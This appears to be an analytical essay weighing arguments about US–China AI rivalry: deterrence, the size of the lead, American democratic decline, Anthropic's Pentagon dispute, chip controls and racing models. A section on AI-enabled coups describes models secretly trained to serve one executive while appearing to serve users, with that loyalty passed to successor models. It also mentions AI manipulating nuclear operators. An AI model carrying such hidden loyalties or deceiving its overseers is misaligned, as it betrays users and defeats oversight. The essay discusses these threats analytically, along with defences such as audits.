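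To carry out a disarming strike, an attacker would have to find every submarine, mobile launcher, bomber and hidden store of warheads, and destroy them at almost the same moment. Thousands of machines and people would have to work exactly as planned in an operation that nobody could rehearse. The defender could add decoys, keep its command systems off the internet and give its forces printed codes. Fearon doubts that even a very capable AI could estimate the chance of success, and few leaders would risk their cities without knowing the odds.

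A perfect shield would be even harder to build. An enemy could use missiles that change course unpredictably, overwhelm the shield with decoys, or smuggle small bombs into the country. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences could not stop. Fearon adds that if AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could hide theirs in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

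Amodei is less confident in nuclear deterrence. Besides attacks on submarines and satellites, he worries that AI could manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons. He also points out that a threat to use the weapons may not be believable. A government facing a drone swarm might hesitate to start a nuclear war, even if the swarm could conquer the country, and the attacker might count on that hesitation. He accepts that deterrence may survive and thinks nuclear-armed democracies should strengthen it. But nobody knows which defences will work against a powerful AI, and he considers the stakes too high to assume that deterrence will.

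Fearon concedes that an AI able to control the minds of leaders or officers would defeat his countermeasures, but he regards mass mind control as fanciful and expects propaganda to produce more distrust and division instead. Rendall and colleagues doubt that he can set such limits on what AI could do. They argue that a threat may be hard to conceive of without being improbable, and suggest that people guessing how a superintelligence would defeat them may be like gorillas guessing how humans would defeat them.

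Fearon's argument seems strong if AI becomes only somewhat better than today's, because the defender has many cheap options and the attacker needs all of them to fail. It is weaker if AI improves suddenly, because governments need time to hide warheads and rebuild command systems. Not knowing which will happen is a reason to strengthen nuclear forces early. Fearon and Amodei both support doing so, and it doesn't depend on who leads in AI.

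The disagreement also applies to a democratic lead in AI. If Fearon is right, a coalition with far better AI still couldn't force China to give up anything it considers vital, so Amodei's entente would have much less leverage than he hopes. If Amodei's fears are justified, China has as much reason to fear an American lead as the United States has to fear a Chinese one, which could encourage a race or even a preventive attack. Without relying on trust in the United States, it is hard to argue consistently that a lead would be decisive for China but harmless in American hands.

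Fearon's argument also applies only to the nine countries with nuclear weapons and to countries with a reliable nuclear ally. He accepts that better AI could help a state take territory from a country without nuclear weapons, and perhaps marginal territory from a nuclear power. Azerbaijan's early use of drones, for example, helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. But he expects AI to favour defenders overall once both sides have it, because attackers must cross open ground where sensors can find them and accurate weapons can hit them.

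### Which capability, how large a gap and for how long?

Bauschard agrees that the United States should keep pace with China, but he objects that Amodei infers Chinese domination directly from a Chinese lead. A country can lead in benchmark scores, cyberattacks, robotics, manufacturing or the everyday use of AI, and different countries may lead in each. He wants advocates to say which capability they mean, whether it works outside a laboratory, how many systems the country can deploy, whether those systems would defeat the other side's countermeasures, and whether the advantage would outlast the next model release.

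These demands are reasonable, and some advocates can partly meet them. Most estimates of the current gap are for AI models. In April 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said American AI was three to six months ahead, according to The Star's *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race* (2026). In Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Chhabra put the lead at six to nine months and thought it could be around 18 months if Chinese companies stopped distilling American models. Anthropic says the gap in computing power is larger.

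A lead of six months probably matters most in software. Chhabra's example of cyberattacks answers most of Bauschard's questions. A model that finds flaws in an enemy's systems can be useful within days, without a new factory. The advantage may be brief, since defenders can repair the flaws once they have a similar model, but an attacker could do a great deal of damage in the meantime.

Drones take time to field because, as Bauschard points out, somebody has to obtain the minerals, make the parts, train the units and move everything to the battlefield. Fearon thinks the greatest military benefits may go to whichever country uses AI to reform its defence industry, which is largely a political problem. A six-month lead in models could easily disappear before the first new weapon leaves the factory. The sceptics' case is weaker for China, which makes most of the world's civilian drones and so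 might turn a lead in AI into a drone army faster than the United States could.

The premise is easiest to specify for Taiwan. Fearon suggests that AI could help China find and hit American ships and bases in the western Pacific at the start of an invasion. China would need better targeting, and perhaps better cyberattacks, for weeks rather than years, and it would not need to defeat American nuclear weapons. He thinks the United States and its partners could reduce the danger by hiding and dispersing their missiles, but this would take time.

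Much of the danger China poses to other countries comes from its claim to Taiwan, which many Chinese people who dislike their government also support. A freely elected government in Beijing might want the island just as much. But Taiwan is also a democracy, and democracies have almost always avoided war with each other.

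## Can democracies claim the leading role if they fall short of their own values?

A democracy can violate its own principles and still be a safer leader in AI than an authoritarian state. Its failings matter most if they suggest that it will not stay democratic. V-Dem recorded a steeper decline in American democracy in 2025 than in any other year since 1789. The third premise, that democracies deserve trust with a lead, therefore holds at best in its weak form, which is that they are safer than authoritarian states as long as the law restrains them.

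Critics of the premise tend to conflate four objections: that democracies are hypocrites, that they lack the standing to enforce values they violate, that they may not be democracies for much longer, and that their talk of values hides commercial or national interests.

### Hypocrisy and standing

Hypocrisy has no bearing on the first two premises, which concern what authoritarian governments will do. The wars that the United States has fought since 2001 do not refute Amodei's claim that AI could make Chinese repression much worse, just as a heavy drinker's habit does not refute his warning that alcohol damages the liver. But the third premise is a prediction about democracies, so their record counts as evidence. If a government has often broken its rules when it could get away with it, we should expect it to break some of them when it has much better AI.

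Standing concerns who may blame or punish. The philosopher R. Jay Wallace argued in 2010 that hypocrites wrong the people they blame, because they shield themselves from criticism they readily direct at others. The philosopher G. A. Cohen pointed out in 2006 that people can also lose standing by helping to bring about what they condemn. Both points apply to the United States, whose companies sold surveillance tools that ended up in Xinjiang and whose government has approved advanced chips for the unelected government of the UAE.

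A country can justly defend itself even if it falls short of its own values, though. Refusing to sell chips that could guide missiles is much like self-defense, whereas withholding medicines until a government holds elections is closer to punishment. The objection therefore has more force against the entente strategy of October 2024, which made benefits conditional on support for democracy, than against export controls with a military purpose.

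A government can also recover some standing by accepting the rule it imposes on others. Members of the coalition that Amodei proposed in June 2026 would have to reject AI-powered repression. This would answer the objection if the other members could enforce the standard against the United States, but that would be hard while they depended on American chips. Denmark, Sweden and Norway, which have V-Dem's highest scores, could criticise China with more authority, but none of them builds frontier models.

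### Will the United States still be a democracy?

On V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index, the United States fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025, and from 20th to 51st place among 179 countries. V-Dem calculates that only 36 of the 25,464 yearly observations in its data show a larger one-year drop. The largest was in the Netherlands in 1940, the year of the German invasion. According to Nord and colleagues, a comparable decline took more than four years under Viktor Orbán in Hungary and about a decade under Narendra Modi in India.

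Most of the fall came from weaker limits on the president. V-Dem's measure of legislative constraints dropped from 0.86 to 0.61, its lowest level in over a century, because experts judged Congress had become unlikely to investigate illegal or unconstitutional acts by the executive. President Trump signed 225 executive orders in 2025, while Congress passed 49 laws, nearly all on minor matters. The measure of judicial constraints fell less, from 0.90 to 0.84. This matters particularly for Aschenbrenner's argument, since he trusts the United States with superintelligence because of its checks and balances.

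The scores are expert judgements, typically from five or more people for each indicator. V-Dem puts the plausible range for the United States at 0.51 to 0.62, so even the top of the range is far below the 2024 estimate. That range does not account for biases that the experts share. This is a reason for caution, because many of the experts are academics and the administration has clashed with universities. KEYT, an American television station, notes that right-wing critics deride V-Dem as "Soros-funded" because George Soros's foundation is one of its many funders, but this is weak evidence about the scores. Freedom House, which uses different analysts, still gives the United States 81 points out of 100.

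V-Dem also reassesses elections only in election years, so its 2025 figures rest on the 2024 vote, which Nord and colleagues consider free and fair. They called the November 2026 midterms decisive. As long as elections stay free and fair, voters can still vote a president's party out, even if Congress seldom uses its powers.

*Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) cites a finding that only about a fifth of democracies that start to become more authoritarian avoid a breakdown. But few of those countries were as rich as the United States or had been democratic for as long. Voters also reversed such a decline in Brazil's 2022 election and Poland's 2023 election.

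Timing is a problem for advocates of an American lead. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028, and the next president takes office in January 2029. If Anthropic is right, the administration that presided over the decline will make the first decisions about how to use the technology. Someone who expects transformative AI ten years later can give more weight to the chance of recovery, but also has to consider that several more elections could go badly.

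### Could a few people use AI to seize power?

AI could make democracies less stable. Von Knebel reviewed research on why rulers gave ordinary people the vote, and found that they often did so because they needed willing soldiers for mass armies, taxes to pay for wars, and educated workers. He argues that if machines could fight and do most of the work, rulers would have less reason to keep sharing power.

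His argument explains why elites might stop wanting democracy, but not how they would abolish it. Norway's government gets a great deal of money from oil, which takes few people to produce, yet the country remains one of the most democratic in the world. It had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. Countries that are firmly democratic when transformative AI arrives could also stay democratic, which makes the American decline more worrying.

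Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe faster routes in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. A coup has always needed the cooperation of many people, and they identify three ways in which AI could remove that need:

- **Open loyalty to one leader.** A president or general replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally. He can justify this by saying that the armed forces need a clear chain of command.
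- **Secret loyalty.** A company's chief executive, or someone else with enough access, trains a model to serve him while it appears to serve its users. If the model helps to build its successors, it can pass the loyalty on, and armies and ministries may later adopt those successors.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, to hack, to persuade or to design weapons, while nobody else has AI good enough to detect or resist them.

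South Korea shows why it matters that soldiers can hesitate to carry out orders. When its president declared martial law in December 2024, a woman grabbed a soldier's rifle and asked whether he was ashamed, and the soldier backed down. The Preamble quotes the law professor Matthew Tokson, who argues that an automated police force would have no such reservations. Parliament voted the decree down within hours, and V-Dem recorded a significant improvement in South Korean democracy the following year.

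The LessWrong commenter mako yass objected that a conspiracy inside an AI company would need several researchers who were all willing to do something plainly evil and illegal, trusted one another not to cheat, and never told anyone. He found it easier to imagine a chief executive acting alone through a hidden backdoor. Another commenter, sanyer, replied that the researchers might themselves be AI systems. That seems right if AI systems do most AI development, but the conspirators would still have to hide their work from auditors and rival companies.

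Davidson and his co-authors propose defences that follow from the three routes. Developers should train models to refuse to help with a coup and let outsiders audit them for hidden loyalties. Several independent groups should have access to the strongest systems, and governments should buy military AI from more than one supplier, so that nobody controls enough AI to seize power. Congress and the courts would also need good AI to understand what they are overseeing.

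The large lead that protects a democracy from China could leave it more exposed to its own leaders, because the further one project is ahead of everyone else, the fewer outsiders can tell what it is doing. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) similarly doubt that a state that won an AI race would remain stable. Even so, the danger of a coup does not make authoritarian states better leaders, since in China a small group already holds power.

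### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Amodei's answer to these dangers, written in January 2026, is that democracies should use AI for national defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries", as The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports. He therefore rules out mass surveillance and propaganda at home. He considers autonomous weapons a harder case because they could help to defend a democracy, but he worries that too few people would have a "finger on the button". American law already forbids much mass surveillance, but he suggested new legislation or even a constitutional amendment to cover what AI makes possible.

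Within weeks, Anthropic was in a dispute with its own government over two of these uses. It had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. In talks over new terms, it asked for assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes. Anthropic did not agree by the late February deadline set by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth.

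Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, and Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. The law firm Venable quotes both orders in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026). In early March the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws.

The government's case was partly practical. Its lawyers argued in May that the armed forces could not rely on a supplier that might withdraw its product at any time because of its "ideological" views, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon also said it did not intend to use Claude for the two disputed purposes, and that Trump accused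 the company of trying to "strong-arm" the government by dictating military policy. One can also reasonably object on democratic grounds to a private company deciding which lawful weapons the country may have, because voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive.

Anthropic argued that the designation was arbitrary, exceeded the Pentagon's authority and violated the Constitution. It also has a democratic argument, because Congress has not yet decided what AI surveillance the law should allow, and until it does, "all lawful purposes" lets the executive use every gap in the law. A supplier that declines to sell a service isn't making military policy, since the Pentagon can buy from someone else. If the government did not plan to use Claude in these ways, it is hard to see why it could not promise not to, though it may have objected to the precedent.

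The courts split on the two designations. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one as a violation of Anthropic's constitutional rights. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) quotes her as writing that the "empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" to punish critics. She noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to see Claude's continued use in its systems as a security risk. The restrictions on military use therefore remained, and Anthropic said it was considering a further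 appeal.

The dispute gives some support to both sides of the argument about trust. A company refused its government's demands, criticised it publicly and won in one of two courts. A Chinese company could hardly expect to do the same. But the government imposed a severe penalty on a company that had asked it not to conduct mass surveillance of its own citizens, and the penalty partly survived. Other suppliers may conclude that asking for limits is too risky.

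The case also shows a weakness in Amodei's rule, which works only if someone has the power to enforce it. A contract clause worked only until the customer rejected it. The rule is also much stricter at home than abroad. Amodei wants democracies to use AI to undermine authoritarian governments from within, and Anthropic's condition on surveillance covered Americans but not people in other countries, such as Brazil or Indonesia.

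### Is the language of values a cover for other interests?

Two studies examine how companies and politicians use the race with China in debates about regulation. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. She sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented and grouped their statements into themes. She found that senators took up three ideas from the industry: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies are building it in line with American values. She calls the last of these "AI nationalism".

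In one hearing, the chief executive of a deepfake-detection company warned senators against a Chinese, "state-driven" approach to regulation and praised the American, market-driven one. In another, Senator Chris Coons worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the values of the Communist Party, and asked how to promote AI that strengthens open societies. Leach argues that such language makes strict regulation look un-American.

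Her study shows that companies and senators used the same language, but not that the senators got it from the companies. Coons may have worried about the Communist Party long before he met anyone from OpenAI. Leach did not count how often each theme came up or compare these hearings with others. She describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, but only about half of the people on her own list are. Sam Altman also asked for a licensing system for powerful models at one of the hearings, which doesn't fit a simple account of companies resisting rules.

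In the law article *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for what the race argument is supposed to justify, the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win. In March 2025, OpenAI warned the US government of a Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google wrote that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition. Two months later, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Supporters defended the ban as necessary to beat China, but it did not become law.

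Abiri asks whether deregulation would help win the AI race, without disputing that there is one. That would require a lasting lead, rules that slow companies down a great deal, and a gain in security that outweighs the added danger. He rejects all three because the gap between the best American and Chinese models on one comparison shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, clear rules can attract investment, and weaker oversight makes it easier for anyone to misuse AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. His point about the lead is the most damaging, although a small gap in test scores can hide a larger one in computing power or performance on long tasks. He concludes that the argument for deregulation survives because it serves companies that want freedom from oversight and politicians who want a simple story.

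That may be true, but an argument can suit a company's interests and still be sincere and correct. What companies do when their values cost them money is more revealing. Nvidia, which sells chips, argues that American leadership requires selling them to China, while Anthropic, which competes with Chinese laboratories, argues that it requires withholding them. Each position favours the company's own business, which is a reason to check the arguments carefully and to give the companies' sincerity little weight either way.

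Anthropic's record is mixed. It lost its Pentagon business over its two conditions, and Amodei said in February 2026 that cutting off Chinese-linked companies had cost it several hundred million dollars in revenue. He also opposed the proposed ban on state AI laws in 2025, so he did not use the race as a reason to avoid regulation. But in July 2025, Wired published a leaked memo in which he told employees that Anthropic would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. He admitted that this would probably enrich dictators and that he was "not thrilled about it", but wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

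The memo also offers a defence. Amodei estimated that the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and he thought it would be much harder to stay at the frontier without some of that money. He wanted purely financial stakes that gave the investors no control, and he still opposed building large training clusters in the Gulf because he thought it was dangerous to hand the AI supply chain to authoritarian governments. He also argued that it is not inconsistent to want a ban on something, fail to get it, and then reluctantly do what all one's competitors do.

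The last argument is sound in itself, since someone can consistently vote for higher taxes without volunteering to pay extra. But it does not remove the danger. As Amodei acknowledged, an investor without a vote can still gain influence if the company hopes for more of its money. The argument also resembles the chip-maker's claim that if Americans do not sell to China, somebody else will, which Amodei rejects. He can plausibly reply that chips are far more dangerous than dividends, but then the deciding factor is danger rather than the dictators' lack of democratic values.

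OpenAI defends its data centre in Abu Dhabi in a similar way. It argues that it is better for democracies to export AI than to leave the market to China, and Altman said that the project would let important breakthroughs "emerge from more places and benefit the world". This is a respectable argument for trade with the UAE but a weak one for calling the result democratic AI, because it would justify a sale to almost any government that might otherwise buy from Huawei.

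Anthropic has faced a different accusation of pretext. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, and David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused it of spreading fear to get regulation that would hurt its competitors. Amodei rejected this and pointed to the company's cooperation with the government. So critics accuse AI companies of using values both to escape regulation and to get it, and the motive must vary from company to company.

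### Is an American lead better than a Chinese one?

None of these objections shows that China would do better. In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, Tomás B. (2025) asked LessWrong's readers to justify the assumption that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) would be better under the US government's control than under the Chinese Communist Party's. He is a citizen of neither country and said it was not obvious to him which side to cheer for. The 87 comments contain some of the most direct arguments on the question.

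Erich Grunewald argued that the United States is better at noticing and correcting mistakes, which is probably the best reason to prefer it. It has a freer press, independent courts, many non-profit organisations and voters with some influence, so the world would be more likely to hear about an accident or a reckless decision. Another commenter replied that the leading laboratories publish little wherever they are. That is a fair criticism of companies, but journalists and courts can still force some facts into the open, as they did in the Pentagon dispute.

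Jackson Wagner added that far more people work on the danger of losing control of AI in the United States than in China, and asked where the Chinese equivalents of the main Western safety organisations were. Mitchell Porter pointed to a 2024 report in which the Beijing-based Concordia AI counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on frontier model safety and identified 11 important research groups. The United States therefore seems to have an advantage on safety, but a smaller one than many people assume, and it has little to do with elections.

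A commenter who favoured China expected the Communist Party to share the wealth from AI more equally, since American productivity growth has mostly enriched the rich. Wagner replied that Xi Jinping opposes what he calls "welfarism" and has been reluctant to support household spending. He also thought that if AI took people's jobs, American voters could force the government to change policy quickly, whereas the Chinese would have to hope their leaders changed their minds. His reply is persuasive only if elections still matter once governments no longer need workers.

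The American case is weaker for people who live in neither country. Ben, a commenter, preferred American values but said Americans tend to think them right for everyone, while Chinese leaders may be content to let foreigners live differently. He thought this made world domination by a single power more likely under an American lead. Another non-American doubted that Trump cared more about the rest of the world than the Communist Party does, and thought the best argument for the United States was that somebody else would replace him within four years. But people in Taiwan have very good reasons to fear a Chinese lead, and Hong Kong and Xinjiang show how the party treats people under its control who resist it.

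Part of the disagreement is about what makes a future good. *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, judges a Chinese-led future mainly by people's welfare and finds some common objections to the party less decisive over the long term. Its author accepts that such a future looks considerably worse to anyone who values democracy or human rights for their own sake. They would consider it a serious loss if a contented population could never change its government, though judged by welfare alone that future would be a success. But even someone who cares only about welfare should want a way to remove rulers who turn out to be cruel or incompetent, particularly if AI could keep them in power indefinitely.

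Several commenters thought the comparison between democracies and authoritarian states would stop mattering at the highest levels of AI capability. Sanyer argued that whoever controlled a superintelligence inside a democracy would gain so much power over everyone else that checks and balances would collapse. If so, the question is which few people would be in charge, and a constitution would help mainly by influencing who they were and what they had to agree to beforehand.

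On balance, the United States seems the better of the two, because its courts still rule against the government and its last presidential election was free and fair, even though V-Dem has measured a steep decline since. This gives Americans and their democratic allies a fairly strong reason to prefer its lead, and most other people a weaker one. It is not a reason to want American dominance, because foreigners would then depend on the restraint of a government they can't vote out. Grunewald pointed out that hardly anyone gets to choose between AI in America and AI in China. A more realistic choice is between a China that is three to six months behind and one that is six to twelve months behind, so the advantages of American institutions have to justify only a few extra months and any downsides of gaining them.

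## Does excluding authoritarian states make the world safer or freer?

Chip controls have helped keep China's computing power well below that of the United States, yet the best public Chinese model is only about three months behind. That lead is far too short to allow the extra year or two of safety work that Amodei wants. Research on sanctions also gives little reason to expect that exclusion will make China more democratic, although conditional offers have changed some smaller countries. The fourth premise is that exclusion secures a democratic lead with acceptable downsides. Only its weak form, that exclusion delays the rival somewhat, therefore has decent support.

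### How far behind is China?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models, which anyone can download, take to match a closed model's earlier score. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, so 93 days is a reasonable estimate of the gap between the two countries. The true gap may be larger, because American companies have given some of their strongest models only to selected partners.

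Most other estimates are somewhat higher. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that open-weight models have lagged by four months on average since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gets 4.4 months by comparing the length of the tasks that models can complete. For hacking, which matters more for security, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the gap at six to seven months in October 2026. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't easily train on. Public benchmark scores therefore probably overstate how capable open models are.

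The gap in computing power is much wider. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, had about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and Huawei's chips use more energy for the same work.

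### Have the controls slowed China down?

The trend in models looks bad for the controls. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts the lag at almost ten months in December 2024 and at 2 to 3.5 months by mid-2026, nearly four years after the controls began. But nobody knows how close China would be with all the chips it wanted. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem had always been the ban on advanced chips, not money. He had no obvious reason to exaggerate the success of an American policy, though he may have wanted to suggest that his company could have done more with more chips.

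The shortage may hurt Chinese companies more when they serve customers than when they train a single strong model. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it launched an earlier model, Kimi K3, in July 2026, because it lacked computing capacity. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, suggests that publishing the model's weights was practical for Moonshot because other organisations could then run it on their own machines. If he is right, chip controls give Chinese companies another reason to release models that anyone can modify, which is a drawback for people who worry about misuse.

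Chip controls also don't directly stop distillation. Chhabra puts the lead at six to nine months now, and perhaps 18 if Chinese companies stopped distilling American models. By his estimates, ending the practice would add 9 to 12 months. That gain is three or four times the lead in Raschka's comparison. This is one person's estimate, and he worked for a company that wants tighter rules, but it suggests that protecting models could be worth more than another round of chip limits.

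Critics object that controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency. Before the controls, Chinese AI companies had little reason to buy Huawei's chips, because Nvidia's were better. The controls gave Huawei customers who had no alternative, and their money and complaints help it improve. China's response to the H200, the strongest Nvidia chip it is allowed to buy, is some evidence for this. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describing a "paucity of orders" as the Chinese try to build their own chips. He added that they were probably many years behind.

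China wanted its own chip industry long before the October 2022 export controls, which probably accelerated that plan rather than created it. Limits on chip-making machines also make the plan harder to carry out, however many customers Huawei has. Whether slowing China now is worth the risk of losing leverage later depends mostly on when transformative AI arrives. A Chinese industry that catches up in 2033 is too late to matter much if transformative AI comes in 2028, as Anthropic expects, but if it comes in 2038, the United States may have given up its hold on China's chip supply five years before it needed it.

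The controls also cost American companies money. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), by Matteo Crosignani and colleagues, examines American suppliers whose Chinese customers became subject to export controls. The suppliers lost about $130 billion in stock market value, and their profits, borrowing and employment fell. They also dropped some Chinese customers whom the rules didn't cover, and there was no sign that they found replacements in friendly countries. The $130 billion loss is small next to the harm that advocates of controls want to prevent, so this objection is decisive only if the controls achieve very little.

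### Does a race make AI more dangerous?

Amodei's entente strategy would deny chips to China and speed up AI at home. Tegmark objects mainly to the speed. He calls the contest to build artificial general intelligence a suicide race because he thinks nobody knows how to control an AI much smarter than people, so both sides lose if either one finishes. He would have each country impose safety standards on its own companies and build narrower "tool AI" for medicine, science and defence in the meantime. He expects China to do this out of self-interest, since the Communist Party doesn't want to lose power to a machine.

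His conclusion depends on how hard the control problem is. If it is almost impossible to solve, it hardly matters who builds advanced AI first. Someone who thinks companies could probably solve it with another year of work may see the race as dangerous but worth winning.

Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against Racing to AGI* (2025) that racing to build AGI is a mistake even for a country that cares only about itself, because it makes catastrophe more likely and leaves less time for safety research. They also think winning would bring less benefit than it seems, because the winner might not be able to dominate the loser and spies could soon steal the technology. They prefer international cooperation, perhaps backed by deterrence.

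Both philosophers also worked on the 2026 paper by Rendall and colleagues, which adds two older dangers to the loss of control: the United States could lose the race, and the race could start a war. A security dilemma arises when one state's defensive measures make others feel threatened and respond in kind. AI could make such a dilemma unusually bad because nobody can count it as they count planes or missiles. Each side might enter a crisis believing it would win, and one might not know that the other had already broken into its systems.

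States that feared falling permanently behind have sometimes attacked while they still could. Rendall and colleagues doubt AI will provoke such an attack soon, because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons and most leaders still treat superintelligence as science fiction. They think the danger would rise sharply if one side's AI were visibly improving itself. Much of the world's advanced chip supply comes from Taiwan, so a race would also raise the stakes where the two countries are already most likely to fight.

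They also doubt that China is racing at all, and quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who considers the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "almost entirely constructed" by people linked to the United States. They concede that they can judge only China's public behaviour. The claim is more plausible for the Chinese government than for Chinese companies, since DeepSeek openly aims to build artificial general intelligence. If China is not racing, American talk of a race could bring one about.

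But a country can refuse to sell chips without racing. Since September 2026, Amodei has proposed roughly this, combining a slowdown at home with export controls. Most of the objections to racing don't apply to that combination. The security dilemma remains, because China can't easily tell whether the United States is withholding chips to gain time for safety or to become dominant, and American officials often say they want dominance.

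### How much caution can a lead buy?

The best argument that exclusion makes AI safer, which Aschenbrenner and Anthropic both rely on, is that a country with a large lead has time to be careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a simple mathematical model in which this is true, but only under a condition that advocates of exclusion seldom discuss.

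Two teams compete to build a powerful AI. Each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. More safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the higher score builds the AI, and the chance of avoiding disaster equals the safety level it chose. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and its rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind losing, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers defeat as bad as disaster.

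Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety *s*. The other team can accept defeat, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to it on average. Or it can cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ and win, which is worth about *s* − Δ. It accepts defeat if *s* is at most Δ/*e*, so that is the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken.

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.5, which leaves an even chance of disaster. If its lead doubles or enmity falls by half, it can remove the risk completely. But if exclusion raises both the lead and enmity by a third, the safety level stays at 0.5. The model leaves out spies, treaties and voters, among other things, and nobody can measure enmity on such a scale. Still, it shows that advocates need evidence that controls lengthen the lead by proportionally more than they increase China's fear of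 losing.

A lead in AI also helps only if the leader uses it for safety. Rendall and colleagues make this point against Aschenbrenner and note that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would do what people want. Aschenbrenner also assumed that China would not attack first and would then accept American terms.

Even a leader that wanted to use its whole lead for safety would have little to use today. Suppose the United States is *L* months ahead of China, both countries would normally advance at the same speed, and the United States slows to a fraction *r* of that speed. Its lead shrinks by 1 − *r* months each month, so it runs out after *L*/(1 − *r*) months. With a three-month lead, the United States could stop for three months, go at half speed for six, or go at three-quarters speed for a year. In each case, it ends up level with China and has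 delayed its own progress by three months.

Amodei thinks "even an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels would greatly reduce the risk. The table compares the available leads with one year, the lower end of his range.

| Estimate of the lead | Months | Time at half speed | Share of a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | 3 | 6 months | 25% |
| Epoch AI, average for 2026 | 4 | 8 months | 33% |
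| Epoch AI, hacking only | 6–7 | 12–14 months | 50–58% |
| Chhabra, current lead | 6–9 | 12–18 months | 50–75% |
| Chhabra, without distillation | 18 | 36 months | 150% |
| Anthropic's goal for 2028 | 12–24 | 24–48 months | 100–200% |

By any current estimate, the United States' lead is too short to allow even one extra year, and Amodei doesn't want to use all of it. The lead Anthropic wants by 2028 would be long enough, but to reach it the United States would have to extend its lead to at least four times Raschka's figure in about two years, while also slowing down.

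The calculation understates how long a delay the lead would allow if Chinese companies make some of their progress by copying American models, because they will slow down when the Americans do. If half of China's progress came from copying, a three-month lead would allow a six-month delay. But the calculation also depends on the United States keeping its models secret, and a single theft could wipe out the lead immediately. If progress were faster, three months would cover a bigger difference in capability, but safety researchers would have to study systems that changed more quickly.

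The limit also applies only when the United States acts alone. If China slowed down too, both countries could take as long as they liked, so an agreement could provide far more time than any plausible set of export controls.

### What have the United States and China agreed on AI safety?

The United States and China had taken modest steps to cooperate on AI risks before 2026. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023, and their officials held talks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

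Donald Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. Shortly before the Washington summit, Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks did not cover chip controls. At the summit, Xi urged safeguards for AI and Trump resisted new limits, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). Trump said he wanted to preserve American leadership.

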